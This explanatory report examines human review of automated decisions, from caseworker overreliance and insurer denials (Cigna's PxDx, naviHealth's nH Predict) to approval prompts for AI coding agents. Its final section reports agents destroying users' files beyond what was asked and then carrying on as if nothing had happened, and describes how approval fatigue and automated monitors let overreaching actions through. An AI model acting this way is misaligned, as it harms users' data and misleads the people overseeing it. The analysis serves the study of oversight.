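A new caseworker who watches colleagues clear 120 cases a day will probably conclude that nobody expects full checks. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* includes this kind of influence in a simulation of 400 users, who work through 100 rounds of tasks, learn how reliable the AI is and observe some of the other users.

When users only shared their experience of the AI's answers, their trust levels converged but average overreliance did not change. It rose when seeing others accept answers unchecked made doing the same more attractive. With a poor AI system and hard tasks, the share of users who verified fell from 29 per cent without this influence to 0.2 per cent at its strongest setting.

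In the simulation, making checks visible to colleagues reversed the decline in verification and raised it to nearly 100 per cent, while making checks easier raised it only from 4 to 12 per cent. This ranking depends partly on the simulation's settings, which made visible checking more than three times as influential as visible acceptance. With weaker settings, verification recovered only partly. The model does not use data from real workplaces, but its results are a reason to test whether making checks easier is enough in an office where everyone can see that nobody checks.

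### Choosing which cases to check

If the reviewer can fully check only 18 of her 120 cases, picking them at random wastes much of her time. Suppose half of the day's errors are among the 18 cases with the highest risk scores. She would catch 1.9 errors on average by checking those cases, compared with 0.6 by checking 18 at random.

How much it helps to use a score to choose cases for review depends on how well the score separates doubtful cases from safe ones, which can't be judged from the system's overall accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. With 120 cases a day, that would mean 47 reviews for the first system and 36 for the second.

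A reviewer who checks only flagged cases will miss the kinds of error that the AI can't detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this problem for the American food assistance programme. It compares how many jurisdictions would reach a target by reviewing only flagged cases with how many would reach it by adding ordinary review. If the AI flags 60 per cent of the errors it can detect, 17 jurisdictions reach the target with flagged cases alone and 25 with both kinds of review. If it flags all of them, the numbers are 21 and 27. More jurisdictions therefore reach the target with the weaker AI and ordinary review than with the stronger AI alone.

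A reviewer can look for such errors with less effort by checking a random sample of unflagged cases. If she gives three of her 18 daily checks to randomly chosen cases outside the high-risk group, she still catches about 1.7 errors a day, down from 1.9. But useful evidence builds up slowly. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2 per cent of the unflagged recommendations are wrong, she needs 149 random checks in a row without an error, which takes 50 working days. To lower that limit to 0.1 per cent, she needs 2,995 such checks, which take nearly four years.

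Random checks are also harder to evade. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that fraudsters who learn which cases get little scrutiny can keep their claims just below the threshold. A partly random policy can still check high-risk cases more often without leaving any group entirely safe from inspection.

These audits use the same staff time that automation was supposed to free. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studies this conflict in fraud detection. A scoring model sorts payments by risk, and the organisation may approve a low-risk group automatically only when enough recent random audits show that the group's fraud rate is below a set limit. The same analysts carry out the audits and review all other payments.

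Deng simulated this policy on past online payments, with audit results arriving after three days. When analysts audited 5 per cent of payments, they had to review 27.0 per cent in total, because there was too little evidence to automate more. With 10 per cent audited, the total fell to 23.2 per cent. It rose to 29.5 per cent with 20 per cent audited and 37.6 per cent with 30 per cent, as the audits themselves took more time. On one day in the 10 per cent simulation, 2,777 of 3,267 payments went through automatically. Analysts reviewed the other 490 and audited 308 of the automatic approvals, so audits made up nearly two fifths of their work.

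Audit evidence also goes out of date. Deng's method adds an allowance for how much the fraud rate may have changed since the audited payments. If that allowance grows each day by 2.5 per cent of the permitted fraud rate, the share of payments the organisation can automate falls from 84.4 to 5.4 per cent. An agency that stops auditing after a successful trial soon loses its evidence that the system is still safe.

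Workloads can rise far above their average. In Deng's calculation for a set of card payments, analysts had to review 46.0 per cent of cases on average, but in some hours they had to review every case because the evidence did not support automating any. Deng counts reviews and does not model the queue, so the calculation omits the drop in checking that Bartolucci and Vivo would expect during those hours.

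### Cheap recommendations and expensive checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem to the whole economy. In their theory, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing improves and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result cannot fall as fast because it depends on human time and experience. As a result, a growing share of what AI systems can do becomes too expensive for people to verify. Companies still have a reason to use this unverified work, because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the risk.

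Cheaper production puts pressure on reviewers by increasing the number of recommendations they have to check. If an office uses a cheaper system to produce 1,200 recommendations a day instead of 120 and still has one reviewer, skimming them all would take ten hours, and she has seven. Even if the error rate falls from 4 to 1 per cent, the number of errors rises from 4.8 to 12 a day. The value of a single check does not directly change, because skipping a twenty-minute check saves the same staff time whether the recommendation cost $10 or 10 cents to produce.

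Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of skilled reviewers. People learn to judge work partly by doing routine tasks, which companies automate first. Using AI to check AI could relieve the shortage, but they warn that the two systems may share blind spots and create false confidence.

An AI reviewer may also have to ration its checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a reviewer of drafts of company financial figures. The researchers told the model to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours, which made it worthwhile to check every line once the error rate passed 4.5 per cent. The model checked more as the stated error rate rose, but not in the pattern the paper's theory predicted.

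Catalini and colleagues' claim that production costs fall faster than checking costs is plausible, but they support it mainly with theory. They note that the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can verify in seconds. That fits the theory, although these products may also have spread because they were useful to many people and easy to try. A direct test would track both costs for the same task over several years. Checking can also take less effort without anyone working faster, as it did when a highlighted path made errors in a maze easier to see.

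Checking a system is also different from checking every case it handles. The 149 random checks that can show an error rate below 2 per cent are enough whether the system makes 10,000 recommendations or 100,000, so the number of checks does not have to grow with volume. But if 1 per cent of 100,000 recommendations are wrong, 1,000 people receive a wrong decision, and a sample of 149 would include only one or two of them.

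## Human review of automated decisions in benefits, health insurance and immigration

People who receive a wrong decision often have to object before anyone checks it. Lawsuits and a Senate investigation have made American health insurance an unusually well-documented example. Insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a doctor to review the claim first. Software can prepare the refusal, or find the evidence for it, before the doctor sees the case.

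### Cigna's batch denials

Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, drew up a list of the tests and treatments it would pay for with each diagnosis. It called the list PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. When a claim didn't match the list, software marked it for refusal and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. ProPublica, in a joint investigation with The Capitol Forum, reported that these doctors signed refusals in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said that it "takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

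According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director signed 121,000 refusals in January and February. Reviewing each for five minutes would have taken about five years of full-time work.

Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the timing is strong evidence that the doctors did not fully check each case. It doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, told ProPublica that it was meant to identify unneeded or harmful care that Cigna had a right to refuse. If the list was accurate, most of the refusals could have been correct even without a full check.

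ProPublica describes one refusal that was later reversed, though it does not report how often doctors overrode the software. Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 blood test, which had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, because it was "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on the grounds that his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

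Before PxDx, the high cost of checking claims favoured patients. A refusal normally needed a nurse and then a doctor, and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna paid many small claims without review. In 2014 it considered adding one such item, a nerve test, to the PxDx list. Staff estimated that Cigna would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. Reviewing each claim individually would have cost more than that, but signing refusals in batches cost almost nothing, and Cigna added the test. Nobody examined these claims before or after the change, but Cigna now refused them by default instead of paying them.

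Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving routine screenings with the correct diagnosis codes, and that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and in March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the surviving claims rested on Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. In its formal answer to the suit, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the federal law on employee benefit plans and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

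Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, when it and the two remaining plaintiffs filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October to represent everyone affected, and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

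### nH Predict and nursing-facility stays

More than half of people in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, belong to private plans called Medicare Advantage. These plans often require prior authorisation, so the insurer must approve care before it will pay. A patient leaving hospital may need approval to enter a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer then reviews whether to keep paying for the stay.

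UnitedHealthcare, one of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, gives this work to its sister company naviHealth. naviHealth's nH Predict tool uses earlier patients' records to estimate how long a new patient will stay, how much they will recover and where they will go next. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how staff use it. About 1,500 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other clinicians) handle patients already in a facility and use the estimates to help decide when to review each stay. On the review date, a coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors.

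A coordinator can approve more days of care alone, but only a medical director can refuse coverage. UnitedHealth Group says that these doctors apply Medicare's rules to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. If the process works as described, approving care takes less work than refusing it, the reverse of PxDx.

The estimate also doesn't show whether the patient meets Medicare's coverage rule, which is what the doctor has to decide. Medicare covers a stay if the patient needs daily skilled care that, in practice, only a nursing facility can provide. Knowing how long similar patients stayed doesn't establish whether this one can go home. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes a naviHealth document that projected 16.6 days of care for a patient admitted in June 2019. The patient's lawyer said naviHealth refused further coverage on the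 17th day. One match proves little, since a good estimate will sometimes coincide with the day a patient is ready to leave.

The tool could increase wrong refusals even if the doctors never looked at its estimates, because the estimates could lead coordinators to schedule more reviews. If each review had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly ending a stay, a patient whom naviHealth reviewed three times would face a risk of about 14 per cent.

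The subcommittee cites press reports that UnitedHealthcare's performance goals for staff included strictly following the algorithm's recommendations. If those reports are accurate, a coordinator who approved extra days risked a worse appraisal, even though the formal rules made approval the easier choice.

UnitedHealthcare refused 1.4 per cent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6 per cent in 2022. The subcommittee describes 2022 as the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests. According to a company presentation from January 2022, coordinators completed nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that the presentation was wrong if it suggested that the tool decided admissions.

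UnitedHealth Group now says coordinators have not used nH Predict in admission reviews since May 2023. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) put the company's refusal rate for these admissions at 12.9 per cent in June 2024, almost the same as in 2022. If the company's account is correct, removing the tool did little to reduce refusals, and other causes probably kept the rate high. The comparison doesn't apply to reviews of patients already in a facility, where coordinators still use the tool.

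Patients and their families sued over those reviews in Minnesota in November 2023. The judge dismissed most of the lawsuit, leaving the question of whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court's *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions and how the company oversees it, but not the source code or data.

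The order also covers records of performance reviews, pay and discipline for coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. These records could show whether staff were penalized for departing from the estimates.

Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to apply to represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August the parties were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence based on the filed-rate doctrine. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) says that members overpaid for their insurance because nH Predict replaced the review they had been promised. A verdict for the plaintiffs would establish that UnitedHealth broke its promise about who decides, but not how many patients it wrongly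 refused.

### Tools that point to the evidence

Software can also shorten a review by finding the relevant evidence. In April 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee approved Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which directs a nurse or doctor to the main evidence in a request. According to meeting minutes that the Senate investigators obtained, the tool cut the average review by six to ten minutes in tests. According to the same document, the tool was "never a valid source to justify approval or denial", and the reviewer had to verify the evidence.

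Reading the pages a tool has found in a case file is much closer to a real check than signing a batch of decisions. The reviewer can spend less time searching and still read the important pages. But she may stop there and miss something elsewhere in the file, and the time saved doesn't by itself show whether she did.

The same committee considered another tool, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed a person. In tests, staff worked faster and refused more requests. According to the minutes, the extra refusals were due to evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. That may be true, and the subcommittee notes that clinicians still made the refusals. To find out whether decisions improved, UnitedHealthcare would have needed to re-examine the extra refusals and test whether the tool also found overlooked evidence in favour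 of patients.

### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

A reviewer who finds an error still has to act on it. If r is the extra work of rejecting a recommendation, checking pays for her only when

p × d × (L − r) > c

where, as before, p is the error rate, d the detection probability, L her loss from a missed error and c the checking cost.

In an invented example, an immigration officer receives automated recommendations about which cases to pursue first. Four per cent are wrong, and accepting a wrong one wastes an average of 60 minutes of the officer's time. A one-minute check finds 80 per cent of the errors. If rejecting a recommendation takes no extra work, each check saves an average of 1.92 minutes, so it is worth making. If each rejection requires 40 minutes to write an explanation and get a supervisor's approval, the average saving falls to 0.64 minutes, less than the check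 takes, so the officer is better off not checking.

He would still reject a recommendation if he happened to notice an error, because 40 minutes of paperwork is better than losing 60. But the paperwork makes it pointless for him to look for errors, so it affects his behaviour before he reaches a decision. An agency that asked him only whether he felt free to reject recommendations could miss this effect.

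Asking officers to explain why they rejected a recommendation discourages them from rejecting correct ones and helps the agency find faults in the system. But when only rejections need an explanation, officers do the least work by accepting everything. The prescribing experiment had this imbalance, which may be one reason why students followed most of the false alarms.

With PxDx, a doctor could accept 50 refusals in ten seconds. To find out whether one was wrong, the doctor would have had to look up the patient's records separately. Spending even a few minutes on one claim would have taken longer than signing hundreds of other refusals.

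### How checking becomes the patient's job

Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, 300,000 refusals would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 would stand without anyone at Cigna having opened the file. The company saves money by checking a refused claim only if the patient appeals.

For small bills, an appeal may not be worth a patient's time. Suppose an appeal takes her five hours and she values her time at $25 an hour, or $125 in total. Appealing a $350 bill for a blood test is then worthwhile only if she has at least a 36 per cent chance of winning. For a $135 bill, the average amount Cigna estimated it would save by refusing a nerve test claim, she needs a 93 per cent chance, so she could sensibly pay even if she were fairly sure that Cigna was wrong.

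The patient also knows less about the case than the insurer does. UnitedHealth Group's court filing explains that she receives a notice when coverage of a nursing-facility stay ends. Federal rules provide for a detailed explanation only if she appeals, so she has to decide whether to begin an appeal without seeing the detailed reasons.

A patient who wins an appeal against the end of their coverage may receive another notice ending it, and would then have to challenge the same kind of decision again while recovering from an illness or injury. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients had received a second notice after winning an appeal, and how soon it came.

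Insurers have a strong financial reason to worry more about wrong approvals than wrong refusals. In 2022 CVS, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, estimated that automating up to 174,000 approvals of hospital and other inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 per approval. It put the medical savings from 225,000 refusals at $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 per refusal. The $11,000 average includes correct refusals, so it doesn't measure what the insurer gains from wrongful ones, but it shows how much a wrong approval can cost the insurer.

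CVS told the subcommittee that its technologies could not issue final denials. Reviewers could see the automated recommendations, but CVS said it did not instruct them to read the recommendations or base their decisions on them.

A wrong refusal costs an insurer money mainly when the patient challenges it. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to identify refusals likely to lead to appeals, with the stated aim of making the correct decision early. This would help the patients flagged as likely to appeal, but the subcommittee suggests that the company may have been less concerned with wrong refusals in general. If an insurer concentrates its checks on these patients, those too ill or confused to appeal will get the least careful review.

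In a benefits office, the work of checking can also shift to the person affected. If the caseworker approves the $1,240 debt without opening the payslips, the claimant has to find them, work out his monthly earnings and explain the mistake. The check would have taken the caseworker twenty minutes, but it takes him several hours because he has to learn the rules first. If he pays without objecting, the office's records will show a recovered debt and no error.

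### What Medicare Advantage appeals reveal

Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) from the health research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those appealed.

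KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures, which cover 2025. The six largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 per cent of non-urgent requests and reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that patients appealed. The 2024 figures also include smaller insurers and urgent requests, so the lower reversal rate in 2025 doesn't show that appeals became less successful. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals for 2025.

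The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) studied nursing-facility admissions in more detail. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, published in June 2026, covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. The table compares the three sets of figures.

| Requests | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
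|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Standard requests, six largest insurers, 2025 | 12% | Not published | 67% |
| Nursing-facility admissions, 19 insurers, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |

The inspector general also found that naviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests. It refused 14 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9 per cent for other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's refusals, insurers reversed 97 per cent of them overall and 99.7 per cent of those for UnitedHealthcare's own members.

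These numbers are troubling, but they are weak evidence about nH Predict. They cover admissions, and UnitedHealth Group says coordinators had stopped using the tool for those a year earlier. They exclude reviews of continuing stays, which are at the centre of the lawsuit. The inspector general was concerned that the first reviews were failing, with or without a tool.

People appealed nursing-facility refusals more often than refusals in general, and far more often than Cigna expected people to appeal PxDx refusals. The money at stake may help explain this, since the average nursing-facility stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 in 2022, compared with a few hundred dollars for a typical PxDx claim. Hospital patients may also have staff who can appeal for them.

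Insurers refused 120 of every 1,000 nursing-facility requests. About 22 of those refusals led to an appeal, and 20 or 21 of the appeals succeeded. The appeal data alone show only that between about 17 and 99 per cent of refusals were wrong, depending on how many of the 98 refusals that were not appealed were correct.

### How to read override and appeal rates

Critics often treat a low override rate as proof of rubber-stamping, or approving recommendations without a meaningful check. But the rate depends on the system as well as the reviewer:

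override rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

where f is the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly rejects. Suppose f is zero. If a system is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of its errors, she overrides 0.8 per cent of recommendations. If another system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and its reviewer catches only 8 per cent of the errors, the override rate is also 0.8 per cent. The first reviewer lets through 0.2 errors per hundred cases and the second lets through 9.2.

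A high override rate can mislead too, since most overrides of a very accurate system may be false alarms.

The success rate of appeals is a misleading measure of how often decisions are wrong, because people who appeal usually have stronger cases than those who don't. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, 100 of them wrongly. If half of the wrongly refused patients appeal and only 1 per cent of the others do, 50 of the 59 appeals should succeed. That is a success rate of 85 per cent, although only 10 per cent of the refusals were wrong.

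An audit supports this explanation. In 2022 the inspector general reported on a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in 2019. According to the Senate subcommittee's summary, 13 per cent met Medicare's rules and should have been approved. In the same year, KFF reports, more than 80 per cent of appeals succeeded. The gap suggests that refusals were correct much more often when nobody appealed them.

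Appeals left many errors uncorrected. People appealed only 7.5 per cent of refusals in 2019, and roughly 6 per cent of all refusals were overturned. If every overturned refusal was wrong, about another 7 per cent of refusals were wrong but never corrected. This estimate is rough, because an appeal can also succeed when a doctor supplies a document missing from the original request. In that case, the first reviewer may have been right to refuse on the evidence available.

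The appeal may also be a more careful check than the original review. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to look closely at the first appeal, KFF reports. In 2025, the largest insurers reversed 47 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicaid managed care and 43 per cent in the federal insurance marketplace, neither of which has automatic outside review. The three programmes cover different people and services, so outside review may explain only part of the difference in reversal rates.

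A low success rate on appeal doesn't prove that the first review was careful. Van Terheyden lost his first appeal because another Cigna doctor made the same mistake. The American Hospital Association notes that some reversal rates for rehabilitation hospitals ranged from 14 to 86 per cent. That range could reflect differences in the first reviews, the appeals or the patients.

### Data that would show whether reviewers check

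The most useful evidence would come from a random sample of all decisions, including approvals and refusals that nobody appealed. Independent reviewers would decide each case again without seeing the automated recommendation, using only the evidence available at the time. Researchers could then compare the new decisions with the recommendations and the original final decisions. If 10 per cent of the recommendations were wrong and 9.2 per cent of the final decisions were still wrong, the original reviewers would have corrected few of the errors.

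Logs of what each reviewer opened, and whether she saw the recommendation first, would help explain why reviewers accept wrong recommendations. A reviewer who never opened the file did not check the recommendation, even if all her decisions were correct. One who read every file and still accepted the errors needs better information or training more than a reminder to read the file.

Hiding nH Predict's estimated length of stay from coordinators for a random group of patients would directly test whether the estimate influences decisions. If those patients had fewer reviews or longer stays than similar patients whose coordinators saw the estimate, it would show that it does. Independent doctors would still need to judge whether the extra days were necessary, because a tool that shortens stays might be preventing unneeded care.

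In American unemployment insurance, states already re-examine random samples of decisions each year, including refusals that nobody appealed. If agencies also recorded what an automated system had recommended in each case, they could separate its errors from those of their staff. An immigration authority could use the same method.

Health insurers publish much less. KFF says Medicare's administrators are running a test this year in which they collect more detailed data by plan and type of service, and they expect to extend it to all plans in 2027. The inspector general has recommended collecting data on each request, including which contractor handled it, but the administrators neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many reviewers it has, how many are doctors, and how many refusals it reversed. None of this data would show what the software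 recommended or whether the reviewer opened the file.

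## Approving the actions and code of AI agents

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files and reading the results. Before running a command that could have side effects, the agent usually pauses and shows an approval prompt, often a single line of text with buttons to allow or refuse. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found such prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined.

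The user who gave the agent its task is also the reviewer. Unlike an insurer's doctor, she often bears much of the loss from a wrong approval, because the files at risk are her own. That should give her a stronger reason to check. But she may see dozens of approval prompts in one task, and for each she has to predict what the action will do.

### Why a one-line command can take long to check

Suppose a user asks an agent to rename her holiday photos by date. The agent writes a small program and asks for permission to run `python3 rename_photos.py`. The command shows only which file will run. To find out what the program does, she has to open the file and work out which folder it works on, whether it renames the originals or makes copies, and what happens when two photos have the same date, because the second might replace the first. Allowing the command takes a second, while checking it could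 take several minutes, even though nobody has tried to hide anything.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a routine-looking command that runs whatever the script contains. It also describes the opposite case, in which a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt displayed a dense chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. The user would have had to decode all of it to confirm a one-word edit. The length of a command is therefore a poor guide to its effects.

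The checking rule explains why people approve commands without checking them. If one command in a thousand would do damage, and a two-minute check would catch 80 per cent of those, the check is worthwhile only when the damage would be worse for the user than losing 2,500 minutes, or about 42 hours. Losing an afternoon's work is well below that threshold, but losing years of family photos might reach it. Checking a hundred commands this way would take three hours and twenty minutes, probably longer than the agent needs for the task.

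### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 158 of them, someone suffered confirmed harm. The others demonstrated an attack or described a weakness.

User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80, the actions were auto-approved, typically because the user had switched off the prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. Six reports had both problems. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts push people towards allowing everything.

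The reports can't show how often approvals go wrong, because people rarely complain publicly when a command works. They also don't show how many of the 80 cases an approval prompt would have prevented, since a user tired of prompts might have approved the action anyway. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168 reports and failures of the surrounding software to 218, so the user was rarely the only possible safeguard.

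Checking afterwards was often too late. Of the reports that recorded whether the user could recover the files, 40 per cent described permanent loss of some or all of the data. Users usually noticed the damage at once, but in 68 per cent of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. An agent's own summary is therefore weak evidence that a command did what the user expected.

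### How often users approve

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported an approval rate of 93 per cent in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97 per cent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like a low override rate, a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users had stopped reading.

A test with planted errors is more informative. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

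Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have assumed the test environment was safe. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, because it was about to make the automated check the default. Even so, the commands were clearly dangerous, so the difficulty of checking them probably does not fully explain the detection rate of 13.6 per cent. The fall in detection during long sessions fits both approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as prompts accumulate, and the effect of rare errors described earlier.

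Users also turn off the approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in Claude Code in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, against 5 per cent for new users.

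Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but interrupting is also the main way to object when the agent doesn't ask for approval. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and some did so because the agent was slow or doing too much. More interruptions therefore don't show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions. People who keep using the product for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start.

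### What developers report about their own checking

Two surveys from 2026 asked developers how they handle these decisions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeats the purpose "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

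Most respondents said they varied their effort with the risk. About 77 per cent looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain wider access to the computer, and 64 per cent at unexpected requests. The checking rule recommends this, provided the user can recognise a risky request from the prompt. The user of the photo program could not, because the prompt doesn't show that the program changes files.

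Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67 per cent among less careful code reviewers, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the survey gives little evidence that developers who review code carefully are also more careful when approving actions.

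Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. They note that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, so these figures describe developers' habits and don't show how often they made mistakes.

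Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers agreed more strongly if they found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work, or to handle approval requests and other interruptions. These correlations were weak, at 0.24 and 0.22, and eight other kinds of supervision showed no reliable link. Wu and colleagues suggest that demanding supervision leads people to approve such code. But approving it could also make supervision more demanding, since a developer who accepts code she doesn't understand will find the agent's next changes harder to follow. Wu and colleagues therefore offer their explanation as a hypothesis for future studies.

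### What each design leaves to the user

Designers can change what the user has to work out by asking for approval at other points in a task or by letting software make some of the decisions.

| Design | What the user has to rebuild | What she can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each command | The effects of every command, including any script it runs | The combined effect of many small steps |
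| Approval of a plan | Whether the plan fits her goal and, later, whether the agent followed it | Steps that the plan leaves out |
| Rules set in advance | Which future actions each rule will cover | Cases she did not foresee |
| Automated review | Whether she wanted the actions that the software blocks | Harmful actions that the software allows |
| One review at the end | All the changes to her files during the task | Effects outside her files, such as a sent message |

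Users seem to engage much more with plans than with commands. According to Anthropic, they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3 per cent of permission prompts. A user can compare a plan with what she wanted without decoding commands. However, she may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the 39 per cent does not measure how often users find errors.

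A good plan also doesn't guarantee good actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. The plan "rename the photos by date" would be accurate even if the program overwrote two of them.

Automated review makes most of the approval decisions for the user. A second AI model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks actions that look harmful or go beyond the request. If the agent proposes to run a program it has written, the second model assesses both the one-line command and the program's contents, which take the user longest to check.

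In Anthropic's early tests, the system wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The user could often say in seconds whether she had agreed, because she knows what she meant.

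In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The makers of Cursor, another coding agent, give the same reason for a similar change, writing in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

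Evidence from real use also favours automated review, though less clearly than the experiment with testers. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. Users chose their own settings, so people who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

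Zhong and colleagues built a system that follows the last design in the table. It keeps an agent's file changes separate from the originals until the user accepts them, and interrupts the user only for sensitive access. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer interactions than the usual prompts and had the same 99 per cent success rate. In 11 further tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the user had to catch the damage in the final review, but the tests did not measure whether real users would notice it.

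### An experiment with user-written rules

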